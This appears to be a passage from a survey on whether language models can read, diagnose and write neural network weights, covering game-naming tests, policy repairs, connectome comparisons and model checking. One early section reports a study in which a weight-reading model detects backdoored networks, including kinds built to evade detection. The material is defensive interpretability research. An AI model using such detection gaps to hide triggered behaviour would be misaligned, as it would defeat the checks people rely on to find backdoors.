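In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) also distinguish predicting a number from describing what a network has learned. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The toy transformers aren't policies, but the experiments show which parts of weight reading are hard.

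In the first experiment, the reader had to work out a target network's output from its weights and an input. When it had to do this in one step for a block of two matrices with an activation function between them, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. This is not evidence that the reader used the block's weights, because a classifier that ignored them scored 45.1%. The block adds its result to its input, so much of the output can be predicted from the input alone.

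Kabra and colleagues reached 99% by having the reader, a language model, perform one matrix multiplication at a time while ordinary code applied the activation functions and passed the results along. This method runs the network step by step and saves the reader no work, so it doesn't count as reading by the standard used here.

In the second experiment, the reader learned to diagnose networks, answering questions such as whether a network had dead units. It trained on about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of harmless defect. It was then tested on detecting a kind of defect absent from its training, backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the input.

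The measure was AUROC, the probability that the reader rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds, including some designed to avoid detection. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. A hand-made statistical detector matched the reader on the standard kind but scored 0.45, no better than guessing, on a fainter version.

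Kabra and colleagues conclude that their reader detects statistical signs that accompany backdoors, not the backdoors' mechanism. This is supported by another of their results, in which the diagnostic reader's score on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when they initialized it from the reader that had learned to simulate networks. Being able to compute with the weights helped on a few questions about how attention passes information along, but hurt overall.

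### Naming a game from printed weights

Researchers first tried general language models on this problem in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) printed the weights of four small policies as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game each one had learned. The games were Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, simplified to a 10-by-10 grid. Astra named all four correctly without tools or a list of candidate games. For Breakout, it read 17,253 weights and reported 99% confidence in its answer. Takehi and colleagues say this ability is well beyond what they would expect from people or conventional algorithms.

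That number of weights fits an MLP with 500 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and five outputs. The first matrix would hold 16,000 weights, and the matrix between the hidden layers only 1,024. Each input represents one grid square in one of five channels, which had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". So about 93% of the printed numbers were attached to a labeled channel at a known square.

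*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) reproduced the evidence with three lines of Python that measure the overall size of each input's 32 weights and draw the results as a heat map of the grid. In Breakout, the agent's squares stand out along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the moving objects trace the corridors of the maze. Goedecke argues that a person could recognise at least three of the games from these pictures. Nobody has tested this on people who don't know the answers, and one commenter did not find the pictures obvious.

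These heat maps may reflect the game more than the policy. If an input stays at zero throughout training, its weights receive no gradient and keep their starting values. The paddle never leaves the bottom row, so only the paddle weights for that row can change. A policy that had learned to play Breakout badly could therefore produce much the same heat maps.

Language models also seem to be good at finding pictures in lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the colour values of an image as plain text, without its width or height, and Astra guessed that it was the jack of spades. This skill would help with first-layer weights that belong to squares on a board, but not with weights between hidden layers, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. It isn't limited to the largest models, since Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret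 model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a much smaller model.

### Repeating the test with Atari games

Takehi and colleagues published their logs, but they reported only one to four attempts for most experiments, stated no grading rules, and included no controls for answers based on prior expectations instead of the weights. Kundu's replication, which supplied the MountainCar weights discussed earlier, was meant to address these problems. It used a different language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on newly trained networks.

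For the game-naming test, Kundu trained policies on four Atari games. Each policy observes the 128 bytes of the console's memory and chooses among 18 actions, so all four networks have the same shape. Each has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and 13,586 parameters. The bytes have no spatial layout, so Claude could not look for a picture of the board. It had no tools and no list of games, and the prompt allowed "untrained" as an answer.

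Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first attempt. A game counted as read if Claude named it in at least three of five attempts and gave that name in no more than five of the 15 attempts on the other games. The second condition was there to make always answering "Breakout" fail. Only the final answer in each attempt counted.

| Game | Correct answers | Correct with hidden units reordered | Average confidence |
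|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.84 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.65 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.17 |

Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts, whereas guessing among the four names would give about five correct answers. It also recognised both untrained networks as untrained. Claude passed on three of the four games, which met the rule Kundu had set for the test as a whole.

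### How Claude reached its answers

Every correct answer combined evidence from both ends of the network. At the output end, Claude looked at which actions the last layer favoured. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all six actions that include moving up had positive biases. At the input end, Claude picked out the few bytes with unusually large weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then matched those bytes to what it remembered of the games' published memory layouts. In Breakout, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 its vertical position.

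Kundu checked both steps. The bytes Claude picked out were almost exactly those with the largest weights, and its labels agreed with the published ones. However, the first check uses only the weights, and a byte with large weights can still matter little if its value hardly changes during play, as with the sensors discussed earlier.

Kundu points out that only the first of these steps is weight reading, and the second is recall. Claude's failure on Ms. Pac-Man shows how much depended on recall. It also found the large weights in that network, at bytes such as 18, 42 and 116, but did not remember a layout that fitted them. Over seven attempts, including those on the reordered copies, it answered Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each. Kundu trained only one network per game, so a peculiarity of this network may have contributed to the failure.

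Even correctly identifying a policy's game as Pong doesn't show whether the policy plays well, what its hidden units respond to or which action it takes in a given state. A reader can infer how a sensible player would behave, but only from what they already know about Pong.

### Answers that followed the network's shape

Claude could rely less on memory in tests with classic control tasks. Kundu trained policies for CartPole, MountainCar, LunarLander and Acrobot (the two-link pendulum). To hide which was which, Kundu gave them all eight inputs and four actions, filling unused inputs with zeros. But LunarLander already has eight inputs and four actions. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks, including those with reordered units, usually because of the shape alone.

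A second version used ten inputs and five actions, the same as an agent in a less familiar benchmark. Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

| Task | Eight inputs, four actions | Ten inputs, five actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Acrobot | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MountainCar | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| LunarLander | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Anyone who knew only the shape and always answered "LunarLander" would have scored 5 out of 20 in the first version, two fewer than Claude. Claude got those two extra answers from the weights. It noticed that MountainCar's weights on one input were very large and inferred that the input must have a tiny range, like the car's velocity.

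Claude sometimes noticed the right evidence but misinterpreted it. CartPole has only two actions, so Kundu had arranged the four outputs as two pairs of duplicates. In the first version, Claude noticed the matching pairs in every CartPole attempt but took them for LunarLander's two side engines. Its confidence averaged about 0.82 when it was wrong, no lower than when it was right.

In the second version, all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs were right, and all 21 that didn't were wrong. One Acrobot response included the argument that an input which is always zero receives no gradient, so its weights should still show the pattern they had before training. In that response, the count of inputs with changed weights was six, the number Acrobot has. This shows which inputs were used in training, but not how the policy uses them.

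Claude also identified all six untrained control-task networks as untrained, and in the first version it pointed to the range of their starting weights. So Claude doesn't name a task for just any set of numbers. But the range of the weights was enough to tell trained networks from untrained ones, so this result doesn't show that Claude worked out what the trained networks compute.

### Why reordering the units was a weak control

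Reordering the hidden units doesn't change what a network computes, and Claude named the game in 6 of 8 attempts on reordered Atari networks, close to its rate on the originals. The numbers Claude was using make this result less reassuring.

Kundu printed the first matrix with one input per line. Suppose the line for byte 99 is (3, −1, 0, 2). After reordering, it might be (0, 3, 2, −1). The four numbers are the same, so a reader looking for lines with large numbers will pick out the same bytes as before. In the output layer, each action also keeps its bias and its set of weights. The control therefore preserves all the evidence Claude relied on, and Kundu concludes that it mostly measures the variation between repeated attempts.

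The control could only have detected a reader that depended on the positions of hidden units. Rescaling the units would have been a harder test, since changes in scale probably made the trained readers fail in Cha and colleagues' audits, but tanh units can't be rescaled without changing the function.

Kundu suggests reordering the input bytes and telling the reader, or training new networks from different starting weights. A scramble like Atkinson's would be more informative about the inner weights. Reordering the first layer's hidden units without adjusting the next matrix would leave each input and each action with the same set of weights, but the policy would no longer work. If Claude still answered "Pong", its answer could not depend on how the layers fit together.

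### The weights between the hidden layers

In Kundu's Atari networks, 4,096 weights, about 30% of the total, connect the two hidden layers. In Kundu's account, none of the correct answers used these weights. Claude may still have used them, since Kundu could see only summaries of its reasoning. But large input weights, output biases and Claude's recall of memory layouts are enough to explain the results.

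The naming tests are consistent with the claim that hidden weights are difficult to interpret, but they are weak evidence for it because Claude didn't need to interpret those weights. It could identify which game a policy plays from the outer layers, whose weights connect to named bytes and actions. A better test would require Claude to work out how policies with identical first and last matrices differ in behaviour.

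Claude got a similar result with image generators. Kundu trained dense networks with two hidden layers to draw circles, squares or triangles. Claude treated each hidden unit's weights to the pixels as part of a picture. It identified the squares in four of five attempts and the triangles in four of five, but mistook the circles for handwritten digits every time. Here too, the weights it read had named quantities at one end, in this case pixels.

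The best evidence that language models can read inner weights comes from transformers. Kundu removed the input and output layers from three small text models, leaving about 7 million weights with no named quantity at either end. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the models. It had to find the copying heads, components that match the current text to an earlier occurrence and repeat what came next. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that Kundu had found by running the full model. Takehi and colleagues report that Astra found exactly the right heads in three similar models.

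So inner weights can sometimes be read even when their rows and columns have no names. But transformers make this easier because their design fixes which matrices determine where a head attends and which determine what it copies. Claude multiplied these matrices together and looked for the patterns that copying requires, an established method that people developed. The design of a dense network doesn't assign such roles to the matrix between two layers, and the activation function on each side prevents a reader from simply multiplying that matrix with its neighbours. Kabra and colleagues' reader also got stuck on this kind of computation.

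Claude was much worse at identifying the text models' training data. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of the three models was trained on English.

### Repairs that replaced the policy

Repairing a policy seems to demand more understanding than naming its task. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a policy for a car that had to back up before jumping over a ramp but never did. In one reply, without tools, Astra changed 3.5% of the policy's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepts the measurement but notes that it covers one task and one edit. The post's best-known repair, to a language model's mathematics, relied on Python programs and not on reading raw weights, as Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*.

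Kundu tested Claude on two broken policies, with five attempts at each. In MountainCar, the car always pushed right and never built up the momentum to climb the hill. In LunarLander, the craft hovered until time ran out. Claude received the weights, the simulator's code and a recording of one failed episode, and had to write its changes in a single reply without testing them.

| | MountainCar | LunarLander |
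|---|---|---|
| Success before | 0% | 0% |
| Best edit | 100% | 85.6% |
| Median edit | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Weights changed in the best edit | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Standard hand-written controller | 100% | 80.3% |

Success in LunarLander meant coming to rest between the flags. None of the LunarLander edits reached the 90% passing mark Kundu had set.

The diagnoses were correct. According to one MountainCar reply, the last layer always favoured pushing right, and the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. According to all five LunarLander replies, the policy holds its vertical speed at zero and barely responds to height. Kundu confirmed this by measuring how the policy's preference for the main engine changed with each quantity. The preference was about 14 times as sensitive to vertical speed as to height.

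The LunarLander diagnosis comes closest to a reading of a whole dense policy, because the effect of height on the engine passes through both hidden layers. But Claude could have reached the same conclusion from the recording, which showed the craft hovering without descending. Finding out whether the weights contributed would require repeating the experiment without the recording.

The edits themselves required little knowledge of what the trained units did. In MountainCar, Claude took over one hidden unit and made it compute

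h = tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity. The factor of 1,000 makes the unit output nearly 1 when the car moves right and nearly −1 when it moves left, except at very low speeds. A unit in the next layer sharpens this further, and the output weights turn it into a push in the direction of motion. This is the standard solution to MountainCar.

Four of the five edits then set the outgoing weights of the other 63 units in the last hidden layer to zero, so the trained units no longer had any effect. The remaining edit left those units connected but gave the new one a much larger influence. Tanh outputs are bounded, so the trained units can change a score only by a limited amount. Someone who knows that limit can make the new unit outweigh them without knowing what any of them responds to.

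In LunarLander, every edit disconnected the trained units and rebuilt the hand-written landing controller that comes with the simulator. The prompt mentioned that controller but didn't include its code, so Claude must have remembered it. The edited networks chose the same action as the hand-written controller in 86% to 90% of the states they visited. Expressing if-then rules in tanh units without running any tests is difficult, and Claude did it well. But this shows skill in writing weights rather than reading them, and the resulting policy keeps almost nothing of the one it was supposed to repair.

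Astra's repair of the car kept more of the trained policy. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network drives the rest of the way. Designing this edit requires knowing when the trained network drives well, but not how.

### Dense networks written by hand

Kundu also asked Claude to write complete policies, starting from networks in which every weight was zero. For CartPole, Claude put a single rule into the network:

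s = x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark velocities. The sign of s sets the direction of the push. The rule uses only six nonzero numbers out of 4,610, and all three of Claude's attempts kept the pole up for the full 500 steps. Claude did worse on Acrobot, for which it had no good formula. Its best network averaged −172.8 points, compared with −90.8 for a policy trained briefly with PPO.

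Discussing similar networks written by Astra, Maier argues that turning a known program into weights is no evidence of understanding trained weights. But the CartPole policy Claude wrote is still relevant to the claim about dense networks. Claude could have put the rule into any of the 64 units in each hidden layer, so the rows and columns of the hidden matrix have no more fixed meaning than in any other MLP. Yet the policy's weight plot would be almost blank, and a reader could follow the one path through it in a minute. The lack of fixed meanings therefore can't by itself make hidden weights hard to interpret. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the thousands of nonzero weights that act together in a trained network.

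## From readable weights to behaviour

Claude's hand-written CartPole policy is easy to read. But a reader who can interpret every weight in a policy and predict every push exactly still has to find out whether those pushes keep the pole up.

### Two policies for one pole

Take a pole of length l with a hinge at its foot and all its mass at the top, leaning at a small angle θ from the vertical. Gravity tips it further over with an angular acceleration of (g/l)θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The policy's push produces an angular acceleration u in the opposite direction:

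θ̈ = (g/l)θ − u

The policy is linear, with one weight on the angle and one on the angular speed:

u = k₁θ + k₂θ̇

Putting the two together gives

θ̈ + k₂θ̇ + (k₁ − g/l)θ = 0

This is also the equation for a mass on a spring with friction, where k₁ − g/l is the stiffness of the spring and k₂ is the friction. Solutions have the form e^(rt), where r satisfies r² + k₂r + (k₁ − g/l) = 0. The two roots add up to −k₂ and multiply to k₁ − g/l. Every lean dies away only if both roots have negative real parts, which requires

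k₂ > 0 and k₁ > g/l

For a one-metre pole, g/l is 9.81. With the weights (12, 3), the roots are −1.26 and −1.74, so the pole returns to upright. With (8, 3), the roots are 0.51 and −3.51, and the positive root makes the lean double about every 1.3 seconds. A pole released at one degree passes CartPole's limit of 12 degrees after about five seconds.

The weight plots of these policies look similar. Both show two positive weights, and they differ only in that one weight is a third smaller in the second plot. Both policies push against every lean, and push harder when the pole leans further or falls faster. The sign of k₂ is enough to check the first condition, but checking the second requires comparing k₁ with g/l, which isn't in the weight file.

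Rearranging the second condition shows that (12, 3) balances any pole longer than about 0.82 metres, and (8, 3) any pole longer than about 1.23 metres. Both policies therefore work with a 1.5-metre pole, and neither works with a 0.75-metre one. Other hardware details also matter. If each push arrives a quarter of a second late, the one-metre pole falls even with (12, 3). If the motor can't produce more than 1 radian per second squared, no choice of weights can balance a pole that starts at rest with a lean of more than about six degrees.

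An explanation of the behaviour therefore has to include the body. This is also true of the worm-inspired swimmer, whose circuit transfers to bodies of other lengths, and of the quadruped controller, whose joint targets cannot be converted to torques without constants stored outside the policy.

### Animals whose wiring is known

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem for decades. The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, dates from 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that it left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. The diagram was not enough to predict the worm's activity, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

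The most direct test comes from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They activated neurons one at a time in 113 awake but immobilized worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. They compared these measurements with a simulation that used the wiring diagram, signs estimated from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing.

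Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the predictions fitted the data worse than assuming the average response for every pair. The fit improved when Randi and colleagues chose the best sign and strength for every wired connection, but it remained poor.

This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse. In mutant worms that largely lack one form of this release, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The same chemicals can reverse the apparent sign of a connection. For example, judging by its genes, the neuron AFD should be able to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but its overall effect is excitatory.

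### The same rhythm from different circuits

In lobsters, a small group of neurons produces a rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this group with three model neurons and seven synapses, trying five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron. Of the 20,250,000 combinations, 452,516 produced a rhythm that matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 measured features.

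Across these successful circuits, all but one of the synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum tested. The exception, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was almost always weak. We can therefore infer little about most of a circuit's weights from the fact that it produces the right rhythm.

Identical connections don't guarantee similar behaviour either. Five of the circuits that Prinz and colleagues show have identical synapses but different neurons, and their rhythms are very different. In one circuit, two of the three neurons are silent, while another circuit produces a rhythm with the right order of bursts. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* later tested 100 versions of a similar model. In every version, random changes to the neurons' own currents, which a connection diagram leaves out, disrupted the rhythm more easily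 than changes to the synapses did.

The simulations show that very different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but they don't prove that real lobsters differ this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues critically examined that conclusion against their own experiments and models.

### How far wiring constrains activity

Wiring is more informative when researchers also know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). The network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown parameters, because cells of the same type share them. They trained 50 copies to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity.

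Together, the copies correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. Copies with the same wiring and random parameters also predicted this well, but they were poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell prefers. Predicting that required both the wiring and training on the task.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not fully determine how each cell responded. In some trained copies, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group to no particular direction. The three groups were almost equally good at detecting motion, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357.

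Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much sparse wiring helps, using artificial classifiers of handwritten digits. They trained a second network with the same connections as the first and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. But if the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A policy's weight file contains the exact strengths, so its activity can be reproduced even when its wiring is dense, though dense wiring makes that activity difficult to explain.

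A few recordings can make up for some of the missing information. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), one simulated network had the same wiring as another but not its neurons' biases and gains. After training to match a small number of recorded neurons, it predicted the activity of the others well above chance, but the predictions failed without the wiring. The number of recordings needed depended on the complexity of the network's activity, not on its number of neurons.

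The newest simulations add a body. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons, built from the wiring of a female fly and run in a closed loop with a simulated body. The network was not trained, and its neuron parameters came from an earlier model of the brain. The paper traces the network's failures to an electrical synapse and ongoing activity, neither of which is in the wiring diagram.

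Most of these unknowns are peculiar to biology:

| What an animal's wiring diagram leaves uncertain | In a policy network with stored weights |
|---|---|
| Sign and exact strength of each connection | Stored in the weight matrices |
| How each neuron responds to its input | Given by the bias and the activation function |
| Signals that travel outside the connections | None |
| Changes from learning or from the animal's chemical state | None, if the weights stay fixed after training |
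| The body and its surroundings | Also missing |

The worm's history is therefore weak evidence that nobody can predict behaviour from a policy's weights, because researchers never had the equivalent of a complete weight file for the worm. Only the last row of the table applies equally to the worm and to a policy. Policies do resemble the lobster simulations in one respect, which is that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, every pair with k₁ above 9.81 and a positive k₂ balances the one-metre pole.

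### Calculating behaviour with a model checker

For the pole, one equation described both the policy and the body. Most tasks have no such equation, but if a task has a limited number of states, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate what a policy will do.

It starts from a Markov decision process, which lists the task's states and actions and gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state. Once a policy has chosen an action for every state, these probabilities determine how likely each outcome is. For example, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a toy model of a patient with two possible treatments. With treatment A, the patient survives at once with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to a second state. With treatment B, the patient reaches that second state with probability 0.4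 and otherwise dies. From the second state, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The patient's overall chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 under a policy that chooses A, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 under one that chooses B.

For larger tasks, the program sets up one equation for each state s:

p(s) = sum over next states s′ of (probability of s′ under the policy's action) × p(s′)

Here p is the probability of eventually reaching the goal. It is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal cannot be reached. Solving all the equations together covers every possible run, whereas a simulation samples only some. The program can also calculate the probability of reaching the goal without entering a forbidden state.

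The program runs the network in each state to get an action, and the weights affect the result only through these actions. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units therefore makes no difference, and the method works equally well on dense and sparse networks. However, it produces only a probability and doesn't show how the network achieves it.

### When most actions are wrong, or nearly all are right

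*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026) used this method to check policies whose weights language models had written. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of the three networks written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, but both still completed the two jobs with probability 1.

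The wrong actions did no harm because they were in states that don't affect the outcome from the starting point. A policy may never reach most of a task's states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) found that a trained policy in a similar taxi task could reach only 252 of 8,576 states.

Gross then added a safety requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger while its fuel is below four units. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then received a list of the network's mistakes and edited the weights. The share of optimal actions rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. A single bad action is enough to cause this if every run passes through the state where the network chooses it. Given the model checker's result, the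 language model repaired the network in one round.

A reader who can predict 98.4% of a policy's actions could therefore be completely wrong about whether it is safe. The distilled lander policies showed a similar mismatch, but that evidence came from sample flights, whereas these probabilities cover every possible run.

The guarantee covers only what was checked. Gross took six networks written for two jobs and checked them, unchanged, on three. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. All six had been perfect on two jobs, because the two-job task ends before reaching the states in which those two networks fail.

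### Deleting connections and checking again

Model checking can also show which weights matter for a particular behaviour. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) set some of a trained policy's weights to zero and recalculate the probability of a safe outcome. If the probability falls, the policy was relying on those weights. This also works for weights between hidden layers, because it doesn't require knowing what the units represent.

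In one task, an agent has to avoid moving obstacles on a grid. The trained policy had a 0.68 probability of going 100 steps without a collision. When Gross and Spieker deleted every connection from the input called x, the probability fell to 0.25. In a stock-trading task, the policy still avoided bankruptcy with probability 1 after they deleted the connections from the selling-price input.

In a taxi task, they also found that they could delete more first-layer weights without reducing safety by starting with the smallest than by choosing at random. So a weight's size on a plot is some guide to its importance for safety, at least in that layer. When they pruned other layers, none was consistently more important than the rest.

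Deleting a connection can overstate or understate its importance. Deleting all of an input's connections has the same effect as fixing that input at zero, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.25 combines the loss of information about x with the effect of a false reading. When two connections do the same job, deleting either one alone may change nothing. A connection can also matter in one task but not in another. The swimmer's inhibitory weight, for example, has no effect in straight swimming.

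The sepsis study shows how much interpretation a deletion test can require. Gross trained a dense policy to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs in a benchmark model built from about 17,000 patient records. The model checker showed that the policy's survival probability of 0.8751 is the highest possible in that model, where the worst possible policy would achieve 0.633. Of the 47 inputs, the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered survival the most when deleted. The same input ranked first in 93.4% of states in a separate test that shuffled the values of one input at a time.

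Gross suggests that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and so may fail on other patients. That is possible, but the policy is optimal in the model, so evidence of a weakness has to come from outside the model. The model has only 716 patient states, and the previous dose might just be a convenient way to tell them apart. Units could also partly explain the policy's apparent reliance on the previous dose if the network receives raw values, because a dose in millilitres covers a far wider range than blood acidity.

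Gross proposes using the same procedure to test weight readers. A language model would read a trained network and name the units responsible for a safety property, and the model checker would show whether disabling those units makes the property fail. This would be a stricter test than naming a game, because recalling the game's rules would not be enough to find the right units. Gross leaves the experiment to future work.

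### Limits on the size of the environment

The main limit is the number of states. Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory to check policies for an agent that avoids two obstacles on a grid. The agent and the obstacles each have two coordinates, so an n × n grid has about n⁶ states.

| Grid | States reached under the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | Checked |
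| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | Checked |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | Failed |

Modelling only the transitions that a single policy uses saves a lot of memory. On the 10 × 10 grid, the complete task has about 119 million transitions between states, too many for the model checker, while the policy uses only 29 million. Building the model for the 11 × 11 grid took 65 minutes, and checking it took another five minutes. The tasks for the policies written by language models were much smaller, with at most 16,496 states.

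Robots have continuous observations, which a program of this kind must first divide into levels. Dividing each of CartPole's four observations into 36 levels gives about 1.7 million combinations, close to the largest case that worked. A robot with 40 observations and only ten levels for each has 10⁴⁰ combinations. Its policy would reach only some of them, but probably still far too many for the program. Gross and colleagues mention a method for continuous environments that replaces the network with a simplified version, but it works only for some network designs.

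The method also requires policies that choose from a fixed list of actions and use only the current state. A recurrent policy, like the Sokoban agent, also depends on its memory, so the state would have to include that memory, which multiplies the number of states again.

Finally, the result is only as accurate as the probabilities someone supplies to describe the environment. The sepsis model takes them from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns against using its results to guide treatment. When only one quantity is uncertain, a researcher can repeat the check with different values. Gross and colleagues did this with trained taxi policies, varying the size of the fuel tank while leaving the weights unchanged. A researcher could similarly test the same two weights on poles of different lengths.
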